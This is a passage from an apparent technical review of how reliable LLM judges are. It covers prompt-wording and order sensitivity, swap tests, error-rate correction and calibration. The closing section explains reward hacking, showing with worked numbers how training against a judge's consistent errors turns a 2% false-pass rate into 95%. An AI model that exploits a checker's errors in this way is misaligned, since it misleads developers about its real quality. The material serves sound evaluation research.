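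Suppose a model answers "B" to one prompt and "The answer is B" to another. A strict matcher passes only the first, so the model's accuracy seems to depend on the prompt even though its answer hasn't changed. A judge would probably accept both.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this argument concerns ways of scoring a model, whereas they measure the judge itself. Even if using a judge removes the apparent sensitivity of the model under test, someone still has to measure the judge's sensitivity. This is a good answer to anyone who takes Hua and colleagues' result as a reason to trust judges.

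*JudgeSense* also says that its strict parsing prevents lenient scoring from inflating the estimate. This argument is weaker, because the objection is about strict scoring. The paper counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, so a wording that produces more unreadable replies could look like one that changes judgements. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance, where 32.7% of replies were unreadable in one arm of the comparison and 12.2% in the other. That result falls below the 90% bar, so the pooled figure excludes it. On coherence, where the study found its largest effect, no judge gave more than 0.8% unreadable replies, far too few to explain a loss of 18 points. The objection may still account for some of the smaller effects.

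### A more repeatable judge can depend more on wording

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), Feng, Meng and colleagues describe two judges that each choose candidate A half the time. The first tosses a fair coin under every prompt. The second always chooses A under half the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. Repeating a prompt reveals the first judge's randomness but not the second judge's dependence on the prompt.

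To separate these cases, they gave each judge every combination of prompt and candidate order several times. They then divided the total disagreement, which is the probability that two verdicts on the same item differ when prompt and order are chosen at random, into four parts:

U_total = U_prompt + U_order + U_interaction + U_call.

The first two parts measure the effects of wording and order. The interaction measures how much the effect of order varies between wordings, and U_call measures how much repeated calls with the same prompt and order disagree. With only a few repeats, random variation makes wordings look more different than they are, so the method corrects for this.

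On 40 items with 48 prompts, lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 reduced U_call from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised U_prompt from 0.011 to 0.054. U_prompt also rose in tests on 320 new items and 24 new prompts. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a smaller increase.

Lowering the temperature can make a judge's verdicts more consistent between runs but more dependent on the wording of the prompt. Suppose one wording gives "yes" a logit 0.5 higher than "no", and another gives "no" the same advantage. At temperature 1, the probability of "yes" is 62% under the first wording and 38% under the second. At 0.2, the probabilities are 92% and 8%, and at zero the judge always returns "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second. If the wording is chosen at random for each verdict, two verdicts will disagree half the time at every temperature. A developer who repeats a single prompt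 at temperature zero would see stable verdicts and miss the disagreement between wordings.

### How order changes verdicts

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, reported this bias as well as strong agreement between GPT-4 and human judges, according to *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026). Later work found that moving a candidate could change its win rate by up to 25 percentage points, according to *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026).

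A judge's verdicts can depend on order even if it has no overall position bias. If it picks whichever text comes first in half of the close pairs and whichever comes second in the other half, the preferences cancel out, but swapping the texts would change every one of those verdicts. KC found something similar with a small Qwen judge. Being placed first changed a text's win rate by at most 9 points in four languages, yet verdicts matched across both orders in only 48% of Swahili pairs and 67% of Hindi pairs. The test used ten reference texts per language and didn't repeat any prompt in the same order, so some of the mismatches may be random.

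Order also changed language models' verdicts in an experiment with legal cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for each party, and 20 model configurations, some using the same models, decided who should win. In one set of trials, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

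Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The judge at 58% chose the same position more often than it chose the same party. Eight configurations had a statistically significant position bias, three towards the party presented first and five towards the party presented second. Others changed many verdicts without a significant bias. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget changed the winner in 18% of trials, but its preference for the second party was not significant.

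Some of these changes could be random, since a second run of an identical prompt can also reverse a close verdict. As a control, Suttle and Lillis asked the judges to decide each case without arguments, and most were much more consistent. But removing the arguments changes the task, because two strong opposing arguments may leave a judge closer to evenly split, and so more variable, than the facts alone. The study shows that reversing the order of the parties often goes with a different outcome, but the control can't establish exactly how much of the change was caused by the order.

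In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small judges compare pairs of responses at temperature zero. For a better control, each judge also repeated the comparison in the original order for 100 pairs.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by repeating (of 100) | Verdicts changed by swapping (of 100) | Changed by swapping, all 534 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 47 | 50.4% |
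| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 19 | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 30 | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 43 | 40.3% |

Since no verdict changed on repetition, the changes in the third column are almost certainly due to order. Larger models might do better, and these response pairs were difficult. On MT-Bench comparisons, the same judges changed 17% to 38% of their verdicts.

Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict which verdicts would change if the responses were swapped, without running the judge a second time. They recorded the judge's internal activations just before it gave its verdict and fitted a simple statistical model to them. Given one pair of responses whose verdict changed and one whose verdict didn't, the method ranked the first as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It did better than predictions based on the judge's stated confidence, its logits and the lengths of the responses.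 The method could help a developer decide where a second run is worthwhile, but it needs access to the judge's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

### Position, labels and the question asked

Swapping two candidates usually changes both their positions and their labels, since the text that was labelled "A" is now labelled "B". Agrawal and Mamidi separated the two effects by swapping the positions, the labels or both. They tested three "typed decision models", which return a choice or score with probabilities instead of writing text.

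On pairs of summaries, Jev gave a text a probability 6.1 percentage points lower when it came first, whichever label it had. Clef Flash was almost unaffected by order but gave the text labelled B 8.2 points more. On pairs of jokes, it gave the text labelled B 8.6 points less. Swapping the texts' order but not their labels would not have revealed Clef Flash's label bias, and a correction based on the summaries would have made that bias worse on jokes.

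The third model, Perplexity Decider, almost always made the same choice when Agrawal and Mamidi sent the same request again. On jokes, only 0.08% of its choices changed. They then told it that 80% of previous readers had preferred one joke and 20% the other, and instructed it to judge only the texts. Swapping the two percentages changed 40.4% of its choices. Readers' opinions might be legitimate evidence of how funny a joke is elsewhere, but under that instruction they should have made no difference.

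The invariance principle also applies to questions whose answers determine each other. If a judge compares two responses and ties are not allowed, choosing one as more helpful means the other is less helpful. Clef Flash chose the same response as both more and less helpful in 67.7% of pairs. At least one of its answers for each of these pairs must be wrong, and detecting this error requires no human labels.

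### What the swap test catches

The usual precaution against position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. A candidate that wins both times is the winner, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

Suppose position alone decides 30% of pairs and the judge is right about the other 70% in either order. If the correct candidate comes first half the time, a single run is right in 85% of pairs on average (70% plus half of 30%). The swap test gives correct verdicts on 70% of pairs and marks the other 30% as ties. It removes the 15% of verdicts that were wrong and the 15% that were right by luck, but doesn't make the judge more accurate on the difficult pairs.

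Now suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of pairs in both orders, perhaps because it always prefers the longer response. The swap test still decides 70% of pairs and marks 30% as ties, but one in seven of those decisions is now wrong.

| Judge | Right in a single run | Swap test: right | Swap test: wrong | Swap test: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position decides 30%, the rest are right | 85% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
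| Position decides 30%, 10% are wrong in both orders | 75% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| A new coin toss for every run | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Someone who sees only the judge's verdicts can't distinguish the first two rows. The last row shows that even when a judge ignores the candidates, half its verdicts pass the swap test.

In Shaik and colleagues' experiment, verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped matched the reference labels only 60% to 69% of the time. When a verdict changed, the verdict from the first order was correct 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. The test thus separated somewhat informative verdicts from uninformative ones, but 31% to 40% of those it kept were wrong. A developer needs labels from another source to find these errors.

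### Averaging, and what to do with ties

A judge can also vote on the same pair several times, using different wordings and both orders. Feng and colleagues used two wordings, each in both orders, which gave four votes per pair. Under their strict rule, a candidate wins only if it gets more votes than any other outcome.

Lowering Qwen's temperature to zero raised the share of tied pairs, with two votes for each candidate, from 19.1% to 38.8%. In five sets of tests at temperature zero, 905 of 929 ties arose because all four votes went to whichever candidate came first. Each candidate came first in two of the four votes, so this consistent preference for the first position split the votes evenly.

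Whether the lower temperature helped depends on how ties are counted. Accuracy over all pairs fell by an estimated 1.9 percentage points if a tie counts as no answer, but rose by 8.0 points if a coin toss settles it. Both uncertainty intervals include zero. The two calculations use the same verdicts from the judge and differ by 9.8 points, which is half the increase in ties, because a coin toss is right half the time.

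A teacher who can look at the tied pairs herself may prefer more ties and fewer mistakes. At temperature zero under the strict rule, the share of pairs with a wrong verdict fell by 12.8 percentage points, while the share with no verdict rose by 14.7. That change would be worthwhile if a missing verdict is less than about 87% as bad as a wrong one. Feng and colleagues' uncertainty band supports an improvement only if it is less than 16.5% as bad. A training program that has to assign a reward to every pair can't leave ties to a person, so its designer must choose a rule for them and report it.

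Averaging over wordings works well only when most wordings lead to the same verdict. If 95% of equivalent wordings would make a judge accept an item, two teams that each take a majority vote over five randomly chosen wordings will agree 99.8% of the time. If only 60% would, the teams will agree about 57% of the time, compared with 52% if each had used a single wording. Such an item is best reported as undecided, as is a pair that gets different verdicts on repeated runs.

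More elaborate ways of combining verdicts do not necessarily remove the effects of wording and order either. TrustJudge, a method that combines the judge's label probabilities over both orders, eliminated conflicts between orders in Feng and colleagues' tests on 120 items. However, verdicts still differed between prompts. This disagreement was mostly systematic, and doubling the number of calls barely reduced it.

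### When the whole protocol is the check

On a strict reading of accept(x, y), a verdict that changes with wording or order doesn't verify the item; it is a measurement that depends on the conditions of the check. The wording is an arbitrary choice by whoever runs the check, and a developer can try several instructions and publish the one that gives the most passes.

The other view treats the model, instructions, orders, temperature, parser and tie rule as one fixed procedure. People don't expect a test suite to give the same verdicts after someone rewrites the tests. The three answer matchers that Tao and colleagues tested disagreed about many responses, although all were meant to recognise correct mathematical answers. If that disagreement doesn't disqualify matchers, a judge shouldn't be disqualified because rewording its instructions changes its verdicts.

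Two rule-based matchers can also disagree, but a programmer can find the rule responsible, such as the treatment of lists and sets, and decide which matcher follows the requirement. When an LLM judge's verdict changes because the prompt says "factually correct" instead of "accurate", neither wording contains a rule that explains the difference. Always using the same wording makes the procedure definite, but it gives no reason to prefer the verdicts that wording produces.

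Unlike wording, the order of a pair has only two possibilities, so a protocol can run the judge on both and treat them equally. If the judge is deterministic and the protocol also treats the labels equally, the final result can't depend on which candidate the developer listed first, even though the judge itself is still sensitive to order. This protocol requires twice as many calls and produces some ties.

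No protocol can include every equivalent wording of the judge's instructions, but the developer can fix a set of wordings before seeing the results, publish them, and report how often the verdict changes within the set. A pass then means that this protocol accepted the item, and other people can test the same protocol with new wordings. If an item's verdict changes, the developer should label it "undecided", because a pass or fail would depend on which instruction the developer happened to write.

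Because a judge's verdict can change with wording and order, a single run with one wording and one order can't be called verifiable, at least on close cases. A fixed protocol that handles both orders and reports its undecided items may still qualify. But invariance is no evidence that the verdicts are right, since a judge that accepts everything would get a perfect score on Bellibatlu and colleagues' measure.

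## Measuring a judge's errors, and what a known error rate allows

Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires comparing its verdicts with labels from another source and counting the false passes and false fails. The meaning of that count depends on where the labels come from.

### Three standards for a judge

The clearest standard for measuring a judge's errors is a reference answer. If the reference answer is 5x and the judge accepts 6x, the judge has made an error, regardless of anyone's opinion of the response. The reference answer may be wrong, and then a judge that grades correctly gets a worse score, but someone can check the reference answer by redoing the problem.

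Many requirements have no reference answer, so developers ask experts for labels and count the judge as wrong when it disagrees with them. Doctors may disagree about whether some advice could harm a patient, and someone then has to combine their opinions into one label, for example by a vote or a discussion. The experts' mistakes also affect the judge's measured error rate. If they mislabel 5% of items, a judge that is always right will appear to be wrong 5% of the time.

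Preferences may have no correct label. Suppose 70 out of 100 readers prefer joke A and 30 prefer joke B. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time. A judge that picks A in 70% of runs reproduces the split among readers, but agrees with a random reader only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Which judge makes fewer errors depends on whether the developer wants it to match the majority or reproduce the split. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, note that disagreement with a label isn't always a judge's error, because some pairs allow more than one defensible rating.

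Developers can also create test items with known faults. Apollo Research (2026) uses a language model to insert chosen failures into records of real AI coding sessions, then filters out those that no longer look plausible. This provides labels without a panel of experts, but the measured error rate applies to inserted failures, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### A strong result with reference answers

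In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions, which a model can write in many equivalent ways. In one case the reference answer was −4ni and the model wrote −4in. The rule-based matcher math-verify didn't recognise the two as equal, partly because the symbols came in a different order.

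Principia VerifyBench is a test set drawn from 200 sampled cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether a response matched the reference answer. Math-verify alone had accepted the response in 100 of these cases, and o3 alone in the other 100. Two people labelled each case, and the test set contains the 168 cases on which both gave the same definite label. The response was equivalent to the reference answer in 75 of them and not in 93. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

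| Check | Wrong responses accepted (of 93) | Correct responses rejected (of 75) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule-based) | 88 | 70 | 6.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 4 | 10 | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 5 | 92.3% |
| o3 | 5 | 5 | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 6 | 95.2% |

When o3 and math-verify disagreed, o3 was right 94% of the time and math-verify 6%. These percentages describe only the disagreements, and they must add up to 100% because there are only two possible verdicts, so exactly one check is right in each case. If the two checks disagreed on 10% of all responses and were both right about the rest, o3 would be right 99.4% of the time overall and math-verify 90.6%. The test set contains only disagreements, so it can't be used to measure how often both checks make the same mistake.

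The other judges played no part in choosing the cases, so their scores are better evidence that a language model can do this comparison well. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, judged 92% of the cases correctly. However, the scores exclude 32 cases on which the two human labellers disagreed or at least one was unsure, and those were probably among the hardest. The two GPT-OSS models also wrote the responses, so GPT-OSS-120B was partly judging its own answers.

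### A weak result with expert labels

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared five judges with six Rwandan clinicians on 524 question-response pairs. Community health workers wrote the questions to simulate requests for clinical advice, and language models and other clinicians wrote the responses. Judges and clinicians scored each response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including omission of important information, possible harm, and understanding of the local context.

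Two clinicians scored each response separately. A third clinician then led them in discussing any criterion on which their scores differed by more than one point. Williams and colleagues removed 18 pairs on which the clinicians couldn't settle their differences.

A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, matched them on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini-2.5-Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight.

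Even when a judge's average score matches the clinicians' average, the two may disagree on individual responses. If clinicians give two responses 5 and 3 and a judge gives them 3 and 5, the averages are the same although the judge has reversed the order. Williams and colleagues also measured agreement on individual responses using kappa (κ), a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

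| Scores compared | Mean κ |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the same judge | 0.90 |
| Two different judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

The clinicians disagreed with each other, so no judge could agree perfectly with them, and some of the shortfall comes from the clinicians' ratings rather than the judges. The clinicians were also biased. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high when a human had written the response. This bias was stronger than any judge's bias toward responses from its own model family. Judges tended to rate longer responses higher, and most did so more than the clinicians. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may sometimes disagree with clinicians because its rating is closer to the truth.

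Other medical studies found much better agreement. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (where 1 is perfect) between o3-mini and human evaluators on clinical summaries. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's HealthBench found that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria.

The rubrics may explain part of the difference. In HealthBench, the judge decides whether a response meets each of several criteria written for that particular case, such as stating which medication to take and at what dose. With the Rwandan rubric, the judge scores broad qualities, which leaves more to interpretation. The studies also differ in their models, clinicians and languages, so comparing them can't show how much a more specific rubric would help. Williams and colleagues used a single simple prompt and suggest that including local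 guidelines might narrow the gap.

### What a judge reports when there is nothing to detect

Usami and colleagues use "dark current", the engineering term for the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness, to describe a judge's preference for one of two identical answers. This preference is easy to recognise as an error without expert labels, because a tie is the only correct verdict.

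In the main experiment, two judges received 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Each prompt came with the same answer twice, and the judge could return "A", "B" or "tie". Under one instruction, the judges were to choose the better answer, and under a stricter one, they were to choose an answer only if it had a material quality advantage. Both judges returned a tie for all 102 pairs under both instructions.

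A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, as with the answer matcher that showed no false passes. With no errors in 102 trials, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is 2.9%. When Usami and colleagues repeated the test with two more judges, gpt-oss-120b chose a winner in two of the 102 pairs under the ordinary instruction. Its upper bound is therefore 6.0%, above the 5% limit they had set in advance.

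The first version of the paper reported a much higher rate, 66.7%, for Llama-3.1-8B. That test used 40 pairs of ordinary text, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs containing only spaces. In the revised version, Usami and colleagues show that the judge named a winner in all 80 blank pairs and none of the 40 with text, so the 66.7% reflected the mix of test inputs. A developer who rejects blank answers before judging would not encounter this fault.

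A judge that always returns "tie" would also pass the test with identical answers, so Usami and colleagues paired each preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length. Under the ordinary instruction, Qwen2.5-32B chose the preferred answer in 82% of the 204 comparisons. Under the strict instruction this fell to 59%, as ties rose from 1 to 67, but wrong choices also fell, from 35 to 16. The stricter judge would suit a developer who can send ties to a person, but not one who needs a choice every time.

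A judge with good average accuracy can also do poorly on one subject. In a larger test with 485 prompts, one judge chose the preferred answer in 80% of strict comparisons overall, but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions. These figures count ties as misses, so 38% doesn't mean the judge usually chose the wrong answer.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

A developer who knows how often a judge errs on labelled items can use a simple formula to correct the judge's pass rate on new ones. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable items that it rejects. The false-fail rate is 1 − sensitivity, and the false-pass rate is 1 − specificity.

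If a share t of the items is acceptable, the judge's passes come from two groups:

observed pass rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects a judge's pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.80 and it passes 62% of items, the true pass rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 60%.

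The correction is small here because false passes and false fails nearly cancel out. If only 5% of the items were acceptable, the same judge would pass 23.5% of all items. Its pass rate is too high when fewer than two thirds of the items are acceptable, and too low when more than two thirds are. Improvements also look smaller than they are, because the judge's pass rate rises by only 7 percentage points when the share of acceptable items rises by 10.

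The formula can't correct the results of a judge that provides no information. If a judge passes everything, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the denominator is zero. The denominator is also zero if the judge passes or fails items at random.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compares three small judges with human labels on 194 responses. People rated 15% of the responses as dangerous, while the judges rated between 32% and 55% as dangerous. The judges often flagged a safe refusal as dangerous because it mentioned the risk it was declining to help with.

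### How certain the corrected rate is

A developer knows the sensitivity and specificity only from a sample of labelled items, so the corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty. Write p for the observed pass rate among n judged items, q₁ for the sensitivity measured on m₁ acceptable items, and q₀ for the specificity measured on m₀ unacceptable ones. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate t as

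[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

If the judge that passed 62% of items had judged 1,000 items, and someone had first measured its errors on 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable ones, the formula would give a 95% interval of about 52% to 68% for the true rate. If we treated the judge as perfect, the interval would run from 59% to 65%, which is centred on the wrong number and much too narrow.

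Judging more items soon stops helping, because n appears only in the first term. Even with unlimited judged items, the margin of error would be nearly 7 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,000 labelled items instead of 200. (For actual reports, Lee and colleagues recommend a version of the interval with small adjustments for limited samples.)

The developer can also choose which items to label. If only 5% of the items are acceptable, nearly all the uncertainty from labelling comes from estimating the specificity, so most labels should go to unacceptable items. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set of each kind, then using the judge's estimated error rates and pass rate to divide the remaining labelling between the two kinds.

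The formula treats the labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree about each item or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. That assumption suits reference answers, and it suits the Rwandan clinicians' consensus scores once someone has converted them into passes and fails. When readers split 70 to 30 between two jokes, the developer first has to decide what the label should represent.

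The correction remains valid when the share of acceptable items changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Either may change when the items come from another model, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of measured error rates for several models without a specific justification.

For example, two models might each be right 60% of the time, but the first makes obvious mistakes and the second makes plausible ones. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for the first model and 0.70 for the second. It would pass 58% of the first model's answers and 66% of the second's. Correcting both pass rates with the average specificity of 0.80 gives estimated accuracies of 54% and 66%. The correction widens a false difference of 8 points to more than 11, in favour of the model whose mistakes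 are harder to detect.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that researchers report whether they corrected the pass rate, how many labelled items they used, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, each with an interval. They should also state which sources of randomness the intervals cover, since an interval based only on repeated runs leaves out the judge's consistent errors.

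### What a single pass is worth

The probability that a passed item is acceptable depends on how many acceptable items there were to begin with. By Bayes' rule, it is

t × sensitivity / [t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)].

The table applies this to 1,000 items and the same judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

| | 60% of items acceptable | 5% of items acceptable |
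|---|---|---|
| Acceptable items passed | 540 | 45 |
| Unacceptable items passed | 80 | 190 |
| Share of passes that are right | 87% | 19% |

The judge passes a fifth of unacceptable items in both columns, but the second column has 950 of them instead of 400. A developer who filters a weak model's attempts at hard problems may be closer to the second column than the first, and would need a judge with much higher specificity before a pass was good evidence that an attempt was acceptable.

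The same arithmetic applies to fails when faults are rare. If 95% of items are acceptable, then out of every 1,000 items this judge fails 40 of the 50 unacceptable ones and 95 of the 950 acceptable ones, so only about 30% of its fails are correct.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, has an evaluation platform that flags outputs for analysts to examine, but most flags were false fails that didn't call for a change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how the company had a second judge re-examine every failure among 2.5 million evaluations. The company then failed an item only when several runs all failed it, chose a suitable model for each evaluator, and rewrote rubrics to reserve a fail for clear and material problems. It reports 99% fewer false fails across 21 evaluators.

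A reduction of that size can make a flag much more likely to be right. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a real fault, and an evaluator catches every fault but also flags 2% of good outputs. It raises about 21 flags per 1,000 outputs, and only one is right. If 99% of the false flags were removed, five in six of the remaining flags would be right.

Part of MagicSchool's improvement may come from changing the requirement, which no longer counts minor problems as failures. To check that the evaluators could still find real problems, the company tested them on invented examples of egregious failures as well as its existing benchmark cases. The invented examples can't show whether the evaluators now miss subtler failures.

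MagicSchool also found that measured error rates can become outdated without warning. When a vendor upgraded the model behind its judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. If the judge's sensitivity had been measured at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.80 before the upgrade, correcting the new pass rate with those values would have given −13%. A negative pass rate is impossible, so it would have shown that the old error rates no longer applied, but a smaller change could have produced a wrong number that looked plausible.

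### Why repetition helps a randomised verifier more than a judge

One round of Freivalds' test passes a wrong matrix product with probability at most 1/2, so ten independent rounds all pass it with probability at most 1/1,024. A judge with a 10% false-pass rate looks much better on a single run, but running it ten times may not lower that rate at all.

Let a(y) be the probability that a judge passes a wrong item y on one run. The false-pass rate is the average of a(y) over all wrong items. If a developer accepts an item only when K independent runs all pass it, the rate becomes the average of a(y)^K, which can be far larger than the single-run false-pass rate raised to the power K.

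| Check | False passes, one run | False passes, ten runs that must all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test, worst case | 50% | 0.1% |
| Judge that passes every wrong item in 10% of runs | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Judge that always passes the same 10% of wrong items | 10% | 10% |
| Judge that always passes 5% of wrong items and passes each of the others in 5.3% of runs | 10% | 5% |

Each round of Freivalds' test uses a new random column, while rerunning a judge reuses the same prompt and model. Sampling may change the judge's reasoning, but nothing guarantees that any reasoning it could produce would expose the mistake.

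Freivalds' test also never rejects a correct product, so extra rounds only add running time. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 could reject many acceptable items if every run had to pass. If its false fails are random, only 35% of acceptable items would pass all ten runs.

Real judges probably make both random and consistent errors. In the Rwandan study, two runs of the same judge agreed much more closely (κ = 0.90) than a judge and a clinician did (κ = 0.22), so running each judge several times would have removed little of its disagreement with the clinicians. MagicSchool's panels of repeated runs may have removed some random false fails, but the company also changed its rubrics and models, so the 99% doesn't show how much the panels contributed.

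Repetition can make a consistent mistake look more reliable. To get reference answers for about 250,000 new problems, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B attempt each one eight times. If at least five attempts agreed, their shared answer became the reference. If the model made the same mistake in most attempts, the wrong answer would therefore be recorded as correct.

### Errors that several models share

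A panel of different models can remove mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose five judges each pass 20% of wrong items. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes about 6%. If half of each judge's errors are on the same items and the rest are independent, the majority vote passes 11%. If all their errors coincide, it still passes 20%.

In the Rwandan study, several models missed the same problem. Clinicians found some potential for demographic bias in the responses, but virtually every judge gave every response a perfect score on that criterion. No weighting of the five judges could recover a difference that was missing from all their scores.

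Williams and colleagues combined the judges into three panels, which they call juries. The best jury matched clinicians on five of the 11 criteria, one more than the best single judge. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched them on only one. The best jury's weights were chosen by fitting the judges' scores to the same clinician scores used as the standard, so it might do worse on new responses.

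Different judges also agreed with each other more than with clinicians. Their agreement would therefore have been a poor substitute for expert labels, although this pattern doesn't prove that the judges were wrong where they differed from the clinicians. All three judges in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* overestimated the danger rate and tended to flag safe refusals. Averaging their rates would give 43%, almost three times the human figure.

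### What calibrated scores add

Some judges return a probability instead of a pass or fail. A judge's scores are calibrated if about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are acceptable, and likewise for other scores. The average of calibrated scores estimates the true pass rate directly, and a developer can choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. Apollo Research points out that scores need to be calibrated when a fixed score triggers a review. If a developer only wants to examine the worst items first, the scores only need to rank the items correctly.

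Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, obtained such scores from a model that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the two options, then fitted a curve with two parameters:

calibrated odds = e^b × (raw odds)^a,

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled responses, though in other tests about 100 labels were enough. The average gap between score and observed accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the next-token probabilities of the language model on which theirs was based. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the model, so an independent test would be welcome.

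Good calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer at 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower is better. The constant judge gets 0.24, while a calibrated judge that scores half the answers at 0.9 and the rest at 0.3 gets 0.15.

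Calibration also depends on which items the judge scores. On problems that the answering model mostly failed, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave an average score of 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. A drop in the share of correct answers can cause such an overestimate even if the judge treats right and wrong answers as before. Suppose a score of 0.8 was accurate when 60% of answers were correct. The odds that an answer with that score was correct were then 4 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 before judging, so the score multiplied the odds by 2.67. If only 5% of answers are correct, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 7, a probability of 12%.

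A developer who knows the new share can make this correction. Otherwise, the developer needs a new labelled sample. Even then, the curve can stretch or shift the scores but can't distinguish between responses that the judge scored the same. On the demographic-bias criterion in Rwanda, it would turn nearly all the perfect scores into the same lower number, without showing which responses the clinicians had marked down.

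## What happens when a model is trained against the check

A check's measured error rates may no longer hold once developers train a model on its verdicts, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the check accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's reward rises while the quality that the reward is supposed to represent falls. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing rubrics before training, cites a 2023 study in which Leo Gao and colleagues found that training too long against a learned reward model lowered the score from a separate "gold" reward model.

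### How a 2% error rate can become 95%

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 1% of its attempts. The judge accepts every right answer. It also accepts 2% of the wrong ones, always those that share some feature. If training makes every accepted answer M times as likely relative to every rejected one, a false-pass rate of δ becomes

δ′ = Mδ / (1 − δ + Mδ).

| | Before training | M = 32 | M = 1,024 |
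|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1% | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 2% | 33% | 64% |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| Pass rate | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| False-pass rate | 2% | 40% | 95% |

The judge hasn't changed and would give every answer the same verdict as before. A developer who used the old 2% figure to correct the final pass rate would conclude that 97% of the answers were right, when the true share is 33%.

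Throughout training in this example, a third of the accepted answers are right, because training favours all accepted answers equally. In real training that share may fall, because a feature that gets any answer accepted can be easier to learn than the solution to each new problem.

A model can learn to exploit a judge's errors this way only if they are consistent. If the judge accepts any given wrong answer at random 2% of the time, all wrong answers earn the same average reward, so training doesn't favour one over another. A developer who generates many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one also selects for the judge's mistakes, even without further training.

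### A rubric judge during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

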